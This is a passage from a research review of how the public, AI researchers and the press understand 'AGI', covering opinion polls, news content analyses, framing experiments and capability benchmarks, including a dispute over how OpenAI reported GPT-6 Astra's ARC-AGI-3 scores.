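Their answers varied with the kind of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning the public was almost evenly divided, at 33% to 28%. On creativity, 37% said AI was worse and 25% said it was better. Many Americans seem to think that AI is ahead of people at some things and behind at others, as Brockman did when he called AGI "jagged". YouGov did not ask whether they would call such a system AGI.

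Americans who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. Using AI may have impressed them, or people who already thought highly of it may have chosen to use it more. Some answers seemed to reflect politics more than views of AI. When YouGov asked about named individuals, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden, and opinion divided by party. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 people listed whom more respondents rated above AI than below it.

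### Researchers

AI researchers have given much later dates than the public for AGI or something like it. The Sentience Institute compared its results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. Most people who answer "two years" would accept a far lower standard than that, so the dates differ partly because the two groups were asked different questions.

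The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of the people surveyed worked mainly in universities, 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

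The article's headline is about language models, but the survey question was about current AI approaches in general. The survey also predates the models of 2026, so its figure doesn't show what the respondents think now.

AAAI also asked whether "the current perception of AI capabilities" matches reality, and 79% of those who answered (about 135 people) said it did not. This is limited evidence that hype has misled the public. The chapter on the subject, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, notes that only 36% of the survey's respondents (about 170 people) chose to answer this group of questions, and warns that they selected themselves.

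The wording doesn't specify whose perception AAAI meant or in which direction it was wrong, so a researcher who thought the public underestimated AI could also have disagreed with the statement. Most respondents probably meant that people expect too much, because the chapter, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is about how to challenge exaggerated claims. But they were giving their opinion of other people's opinions, and had no better information about the public than anyone else who reads the news.

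For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. He defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce such a system, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. With a response rate of 10%, the exact percentages don't mean much. Field also cites earlier surveys in which the answers depended heavily on the definition.

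*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of AGI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

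The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it did happen, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates leave out the possibility that it does not happen this century, much as the AIMS medians leave out people who said "never". Including that possibility moves the year by which the experts gave even odds from 2050 to roughly 2057.

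A footnote in the institute's article defines AGI more briefly, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. That standard differs from the survey's and is in some ways harder to meet.

### The public expects less than insiders do

When pollsters asked about a specific achievement instead of AGI, the public was more cautious than the experts. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The table compares some of them with answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

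| Question | US public | Experts or insiders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% of Anthropic staff | Sacher and colleagues |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% of workers | Over half of Anthropic staff | Sacher and colleagues |
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? | 2037 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute |
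| Will AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years be positive? | 42% yes | 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute |

This contrasts with the AIMS result. People who guessed when an undefined "AGI" would arrive gave earlier dates than experts, while people who forecast a particular ability gave later ones. The surveys differ in date and sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an early date for AGI doesn't mean much, because many of the people who gave one probably had a fairly unimpressive machine in mind.

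The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public is also evidence against the view that the labs have sold the public their vision of the future. Dario Amodei has spent two years predicting AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, but most Americans don't expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A substantial minority, 39%, do. Anthropic fed each person's answers into an economic model, and the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Even the lower figure is more than twice the country's usual growth rate.

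Anthropic's staff may expect more because they have seen models that the public has not, and because most of them do the kind of work AI is good at. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do at the time and about how its progress at their own jobs would affect unemployment. The paper concludes that the groups have different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the economy. If that is right, personal experience explains much of the expectation that critics attribute to the labs' publicity.

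The staff also have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and people who expect great things of AI are more likely to take a job there. But their answers suggest that most of them believe something similar to the dramatic forecasts the company gives outsiders.

The public is more pessimistic than experts, as well as more cautious. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on the field, reports that 73% of experts but only 23% of the US public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. For the economy, the figures are 69% and 21%. OpenAI said in 2023 that AGI could "elevate humanity", but most Americans do not seem convinced so far.

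### Who has heard of AGI?

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they had already heard of AGI. This is surprising because the claim that the term has shaped public belief depends on the public knowing it. Poll questions about related terms give some idea of how many people have heard of it.

From 17 to 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists every category of answer that at least 3% of people gave. Chatbots came first at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8% and images and videos at 7%. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has its own category. Pew asked about technologies, so someone who knew the term AGI might still have said "ChatGPT". But when Americans think of AI, they mostly seem to think of products they can use.

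The 8% who mentioned robots and science fiction offer some support for Bender's argument that older stories shape how people think about AI. Films may affect many more people than the few who name one first.

In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for. Of these, 34% correctly identified it as "large language model", 48% weren't sure and the rest were wrong. Even among people who used AI every day, only 41% knew. Among Generation Z 60% knew, compared with 18% of baby boomers. LLMs are the technology inside the chatbots that most of these people had tried, whereas AGI has never been a product anyone could try. But AGI appears in headlines about the end of work, which probably makes the term more memorable.

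In March 2026, 45% of US adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, little changed from 47% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only about half of Americans had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects on society. People could therefore have strong feelings about AI and only a vague idea of what OpenAI was trying to build.

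Two large polls have come out since the Astra launch, and neither reports a question about AGI. On 30 September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. On 8 October *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many Americans now worry about the kind of machine that researchers call superintelligence, but pollsters have not checked whether they connect that worry with the terms the companies use.

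### Comparing polls, and the question nobody asked

Most of the apparent rise to 64%, from 49% who said AI development was too fast in the 2023 AIMS survey, may come from the answer options. AIMS offered a "not sure" option, which 19% of people took, and 60% of those with an opinion said "too fast." AGI forecasts from different years are even harder to compare, because pollsters have used different terms for the technology as well as different answer options.

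People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow down AI, but 37% agreed when asked about opposing it, which adds up to more than 100%. Some of the 63% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AGI may have agreed simply because it was suggested to them, particularly if they had not thought about it before the poll.

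In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. The panel answered on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, although Altman had announced during those nine months that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". If talk like his was changing what ordinary people expected of AI, it was doing so slowly.

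None of these pollsters recorded what respondents had heard AI executives say. To find out whether Brockman's remarks in September affected anyone, a pollster would need to ask people what they thought AGI was and when they expected it, then ask whether they had seen the coverage. Anthropic had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. A sample of that size would include plenty of people who had seen the coverage and plenty who hadn't. But people who follow AI news closely differ from people who don't in age, education and how much they use AI, and separating the effect of the remarks from those differences takes a framing experiment.

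## Media studies and wording experiments: does the labs' language change opinion?

Brockman's remarks in September can change what a person thinks about AI only if a reporter repeats them, the person comes across the report, and the report alters something they already believed. Researchers have studied all of these steps for AI in general, but have done little research on any of them for AGI.

### Whom reporters quote

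Researchers usually study news coverage by content analysis. They collect articles by a fixed rule, have trained readers answer the same questions about each one, check that the readers agree, and count the answers. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) applied this method to the 208 articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022 in which AI was a central topic. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, including whether it stressed the benefits or the drawbacks of AI and whom it quoted.

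Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. That lead comes from the Journal, which supplied almost half of the sample and ran more than twice as many positive articles as negative ones. Critical articles outnumbered positive ones in the other two papers.

The tone also depended on whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed. University researchers who had helped develop it counted as having a stake.

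| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Nearly a third of the articles that quoted an interested party quoted nobody else. Those articles were almost four times as likely as articles with only disinterested sources to suggest that AI's future would be brighter than its present. Vicsek and colleagues note that a 2018 Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism study of news coverage had already found that business people were among the most quoted sources and that articles including them were more positive in tone.

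The subject of a story may explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a useful new tool will naturally call the people who made it, and one investigating a failure will call the people it harmed. These sourcing patterns therefore don't necessarily mean that companies were in effect writing their own coverage, as a critic of the labs could conclude. Reporters also didn't always agree with the people they quoted. Among single-interest articles, 21% stressed costs (38% at The New York Times), and in those the journalists had added criticisms of their own.

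Grandiose language was rare. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. When hype appeared, it was usually a sentence or two in an otherwise sober article, quoted from an executive or someone else in the industry with a stake in the product.

### AGI in the newspapers

The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent from these 208 articles from America's three most prominent newspapers, although OpenAI had built its charter around AGI at least three years earlier. When the terms appeared, the articles tended to criticise them as unrealistic and as a source of hype.

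News coverage of AI increased as soon as ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares online news from before and after the release. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in its collection came from the first six months of the period it covers, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew roughly tenfold after the release. Article counts rose and fell with Google searches, so reporters and the public became interested at about the same time, and the data can't show which group followed the other. A product that anyone could try set off this interest, which four and a half years of company statements about AGI had not done.

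Nobody appears to have counted how often newspapers have used "AGI" since then, how often they define it, or how often they quote an independent expert beside the executive. One reason, according to Vicsek and colleagues, is that there has been so much coverage since ChatGPT that most researchers analyse only headlines or parts of articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. A headline is the part of an article most people see, but it has no room for a definition. This matters because outlets define AGI differently, as three did when reporting the Astra launch.

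The only study found so far of how the press covers AGI is a conference paper by Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex. *Expecting AGI* analyses how American national newspapers write about what AGI will bring, and concludes that they present it as urgent and inevitable. Watters is interested in how this affects public debate about a technology with a deeply uncertain future. The coverage he describes differs sharply from the sceptical mentions of 2021 and 2022, and newspapers may well have changed their tone as the companies grew richer and the models better. But Watters studied expectations of AGI in particular, whereas Vicsek and colleagues studied all the articles about AI, so coverage of AGI could be breathless and still be a small part of what people read.

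Researchers who looked for hype in other coverage found less of it than critics tend to assume. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. Reporters were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than earlier accounts had suggested. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 English-language articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Some articles described language models as if they had minds, but this was not the dominant framing, and it varied more between outlets than between regions of the world.

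Coverage of AI in business is more positive. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by hand and judged 47% of them positive. Among other things, it recommends that journalists give more space to companies that don't use AI and to barriers to adoption. Overly enthusiastic coverage of office software is a different problem from overly enthusiastic coverage of AGI, though, and a reader could see a lot of it without ever hearing of AGI.

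### When the press and the public move apart

Americans have heard more about AI since ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports that the share of adults who say they have heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. It was 48% in February 2026, in response to a slightly different question. So the growth had nearly stopped by the time OpenAI's leaders were describing AGI as already built or very close.

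People who hear more about AI don't necessarily adopt the attitude of the coverage. For *Perceptions of AI* (2026), the media-monitoring firm CARMA studied 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets and polled 6,300 people in 19 countries. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*, public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while the share of "trust signals" in the media fell from 35% to 26%.

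The comparison is loose. The articles came from many more countries than the people surveyed, a four-point rise is small, and individual newspapers might have affected their own readers in ways that a world average hides. Trust may also have risen because people were using AI more, and it might have risen further if press coverage had been more favorable. To find out how a message affects opinion, researchers have to control who receives it.

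### Two sentences about hope and doom

In wording experiments, researchers randomly assign each person a text to read. With enough people, the groups will be much alike in age, politics, chatbot use and everything else, including things the researchers never thought to ask about. A difference in the answers too large to be due to chance must then come from the text.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a framing experiment inside a nationally representative survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. They chose two ways of framing AI that an earlier thesis by Obozintsev had found to be the most frequent in a small sample of news coverage from three newspapers and a cable channel.

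All participants first read a short definition of AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think much as humans do. One group read nothing more. Another also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" sentence). A third read instead that AI would bring many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). The last group read both sentences. The experiment also randomly assigned people to see pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots, or murderous machines from films such as the Terminator, or no pictures at all.

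The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by asking about developing it, funding it publicly and banning it. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.50 after neither and 2.55 after both. Only the difference between the hopeful and the frightening sentence was statistically significant.

That gap is 0.17 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two groups with the ordinary spread of people's answers). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be the more favourable about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the sentences had no effect. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but a small one in combination with the text. The widest gap was between people who read the hopeful sentence beside pictures of Siri and Alexa (2.70) and people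 who read the frightening one beside pictures of the villains of the Terminator and Avengers films (2.22).

Telling people that AI might end humanity made them only 0.09 points less favourable than telling them nothing, a difference that could be chance. But the study was too small to rule out an effect. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. For the 0.17 gap that is about 550 people, and Bingaman and colleagues had between 469 and 504. The gap between either sentence and no sentence was only about 0.1 standard deviations, so they would have needed about 1,600. With their group sizes, they would have detected an effect that small about one time in three at best.

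They also pointed out that reading a single sentence is weak exposure, and that people who read whole news stories or see the same message repeatedly might respond more.

### Seven pages, and only some minds changed

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier exposure. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans recruited online read seven or eight pages from news articles, press releases and similar texts, and answer questions before and after. They kept the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test.

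Four of the five sets of pages formed two pairs, each presenting the same facts with and without human-like wording. In the pair about language models, one version discussed how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the other discussed "the mechanisms behind them". The second pair was about systems that recommend films or products. The fifth set, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", consisted of articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its possible power to that of nuclear weapons.

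The researchers assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Bayes factors can provide evidence that a text had little effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect. The human-like wording appeared to have little effect. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures included opinions on whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether people might lose control of it.

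Hou and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 experiment, which found that describing an AI system in human terms did not affect people's trust in it overall. One of its four researchers was Emily Bender, who regards the term "artificial intelligence" itself as marketing. The result does not affect her argument about where the term came from, but it is evidence against a simple version of the view that such language misleads whoever reads it.

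The 97 people who read the Doomsday pages became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor over 147,000) and less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). The second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change may come from the questions. The study also had no control group that read something harmless and answered the same questions, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

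Even after reading seven pages of alarming text, readers hardly changed their views on whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence on whether they now feared losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. They add that their volunteers were not typical of the public, and that human-like wording could still have an effect over years.

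Readers may become gloomier about AI without wanting to do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about the threat to jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to build a public movement for regulating AI, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. They attribute the failure partly to the abstractness of the danger, since nobody has experienced an AI takeover. AGI is nearly as abstract, but the charter defines it in terms of who does paid work, which is close to the kind of message that did best.

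### Changing only the name

Other researchers have changed only the name of the technology. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and Hunsicker (2021) tested different names for software that makes decisions about people, in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. The name affected how complex laypeople thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The researchers warned that companies could therefore choose a name strategically.

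GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a different result from a survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, with each person randomly assigned one version. About 82% agreed overall, and the differences between versions were indistinguishable from zero. With agreement that high, however, a change of name had little room to show an effect.

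In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe gave each person one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") with no definition, and asked which of ten products used it. Most people given "artificial intelligence" ticked virtual assistants and driverless cars, but not Google Search or Google Translate, although all ten products used AI. In 2018 they pictured AI as a machine that talked or moved. Even among people given "robotics", only 62% ticked social robots. Inattentive people ticked fewer products, which is a problem for any experiment that changes one word, because some participants will not notice it.

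The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to communicate, has studied how definitions of AI affect people's views of it. Most of its survey experiments, on 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, dealt with bias in AI and how to prevent it, but its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot that tested definitions. In the pilot, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, and then rated the statements again. Their answers improved on average, and the two most effective definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as conscious.

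So one plain sentence may be enough to correct a misunderstanding. But everyone in the pilot read some definition, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the same statements twice. FrameWorks also classed the belief that AI can think and reason as humans do as a misconception, though many AI researchers now regard this as at least an open question. The companies could run the same kind of test with their own definition and call the result an improvement in understanding.

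Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies "AGI", "superintelligence" or "human-level AI". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* comes closest. In a July 2017 pilot, Zhang and Dafoe asked for forecasts of "human-level AI" and got results similar to those of their main survey, which asked a different group about "high-level machine intelligence". Both surveys explained the term. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which left the terms unexplained, the public put AGI at two years away and human-level AI at five. Together, these results suggest that the name matters mostly when it is left unexplained, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to prove it.

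### What people had in mind

Even the word "AI" means different things to different people. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven used a question from the polling company Ipsos to ask 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, others fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had thought of AI in a futuristic way unrelated to anything they used.

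Opinion depended more on whether respondents had thought about themselves or about society. Among those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered any effect on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven says that its overall result "looked familiar", but it was not very close to the original. Ipsos had found a split of 42% to 41%, and its share who saw more drawbacks was twice as large as Second Raven's. The people interviewed may also have made up some of their reasons afterwards. They were not randomly assigned to think about society, and worried people may be more likely to bring it up.

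Still, the interviews suggest that talk of AGI may affect opinion even if nobody believes AGI has arrived. Reading about a machine that can do most paid work encourages people to think about society, while reading about a better chatbot encourages them to think about their own errands. If Second Raven is right about the difference this makes, the term "AGI" should make people less favourable to AI. That fits the companies' search for friendlier words in 2025 better than it fits the idea that "AGI" sells AI to the public.

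### How to test "AGI" itself

These experiments are only a rough guide to the effect of the term. Most of them measured support or trust, while the critics complain that people now hold false beliefs about what AI can do and how soon. Bingaman and colleagues attributed their sentences to "some", whereas most people hear about AGI from a named executive, whom they may find more convincing or much less so. Their theory also assumed that people rely on the media because they know little about a technology at first hand. That is still a fair assumption about AGI, as it was about AI in March 2020, but many Americans now use AI every day.

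A direct test would give readers a short, realistic news report about the launch of an AI model. Researchers would randomly assign each reader to a version that called the model a step towards "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "more capable AI". Half of the readers in each group would also get a one-sentence definition, the same for all the terms. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,600 people for each wording, or 6,400 in total, which is fewer than FrameWorks used.

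The researchers would then ask what the model can do now, using particular tasks such as running a company's accounts for a month without help, and when AI will be able to do the tasks it can't do yet. They would ask about support and worry next, and finish by asking what people had pictured and whether they had heard the term before. If "AGI" changed the answers only when it was left undefined, the problem would be the term's vagueness, and journalists could fix much of it by adding a one-sentence definition. If "AGI" changed the answers even when it was defined, the name itself would be affecting them.

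A single reading would still be a poor substitute for ten years of exposure to interviews and headlines. The researchers could instead send volunteers a weekly digest of AI news for three months. Half would see "AGI" wherever an executive had used it, and the other half would see a plain description of what the executive was claiming. The digests would otherwise be identical. If the two groups still gave the same answers at the end, it would be hard to maintain that the term itself had done much to shape what people believe.

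## Tests of capability set against the claims

Even if the word AGI changes what people believe, it could still accurately describe what the companies have built. The charge that the branding outpaces the technology combines two complaints that need different evidence, one about forecasts of when AGI will arrive and one about claims that it already has. Anyone can compare old forecasts with what happened next. Checking a claim of arrival, such as Brockman's "I think we're there", requires a definition of AGI and a way to test for it.

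### Ways to measure AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, set out by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position*, compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. A program that writes English, for example, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top 10% and an "exceptional" one the top 1%. To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to perform that well on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. They placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI".

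"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them, because laws and habits could keep a capable system out of many jobs. But it provides no list of tasks, and acknowledges that systems cannot be classified unambiguously without a standard one. Two people can therefore accept the whole scheme and still disagree about which level a model has reached.

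In March 2026 a second Google DeepMind group, which again included Morris and Legg, proposed a way to fill this gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty.

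Burnell and colleagues do not name a score at which a system becomes AGI. They think a system that falls below the median person on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and would probably fail at some things most people can do. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further checks. The comparison group is easier to beat than the skilled adults of the 2023 scheme, but a system can't make up for poor memory with strong reasoning.

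Nobody can yet draw up a full profile of this kind, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition mostly don't exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build some. The contest offered prizes worth $200,000, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) reports a similar exercise using tests that psychologists already give people. It defines AGI as AI with at least the range and depth of mental skill of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. GPT-5 got full marks on two abilities and zero on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, concludes that the models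 tested in 2025 fail this definition because it requires them to match a well-educated adult across all the abilities. Long-term memory storage was among their weakest. The definition doesn't specify whether a system has to act on its own initiative or only answer when prompted, which matters a great deal for how AGI would affect jobs.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which is close to the early AGI researchers' idea that generality is the ability to learn. ARC-AGI-3, its newest test, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Before the launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people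 could solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

The foundation uses these tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and replaces each one as models catch up. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

### Two scores for the same model

In early 2026, the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

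The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. A model plays each of these games through a long series of separate requests. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote down. A person playing under these conditions would lose their train of thought after every turn and have to continue from a notepad. OpenAI's adapter also carried forward the model's hidden reasoning, which the testers cannot read, and condensed the record when it grew too long.

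Keeping that reasoning mattered more than the reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% on the highest setting, 35.2% on "none" and 17.5% on "low", its worst result. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

Both scores are valid because they measure different things. The standard score is better for comparing models because no company gains an advantage from its own software. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score better reflects what OpenAI's customers can get, because any developer can use the same features, and OpenAI says it did not tailor the settings to this test. It is also arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who kept their memories between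 moves. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, though they concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and called the result "a material milestone". The claim that Astra had caught up with ordinary people was accurate by this test's measure of learning.

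OpenAI used the score less carefully. Its launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned only in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures. It also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so at least one other company's model could reach a perfect score with the right software.

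ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### Mathematics and office work

Astra's other results at launch were very uneven. The table gives some of the scores that OpenAI published.

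| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | 59.3% | 53.6% | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
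| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

吴 takes the pattern to mean that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails on long tasks with vague goals. This is roughly right, but the scores don't measure how far Astra is from human ability. OpenAI lists no human results beside them, and a good office worker might not score 100% on AutomationBench either. The gap is also a poor measure of progress, since Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was its weakest score in the table but more than double its predecessor's.

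On broader measures Astra was not far ahead of its rivals, so if general ability made it AGI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had about as good a claim. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, just ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

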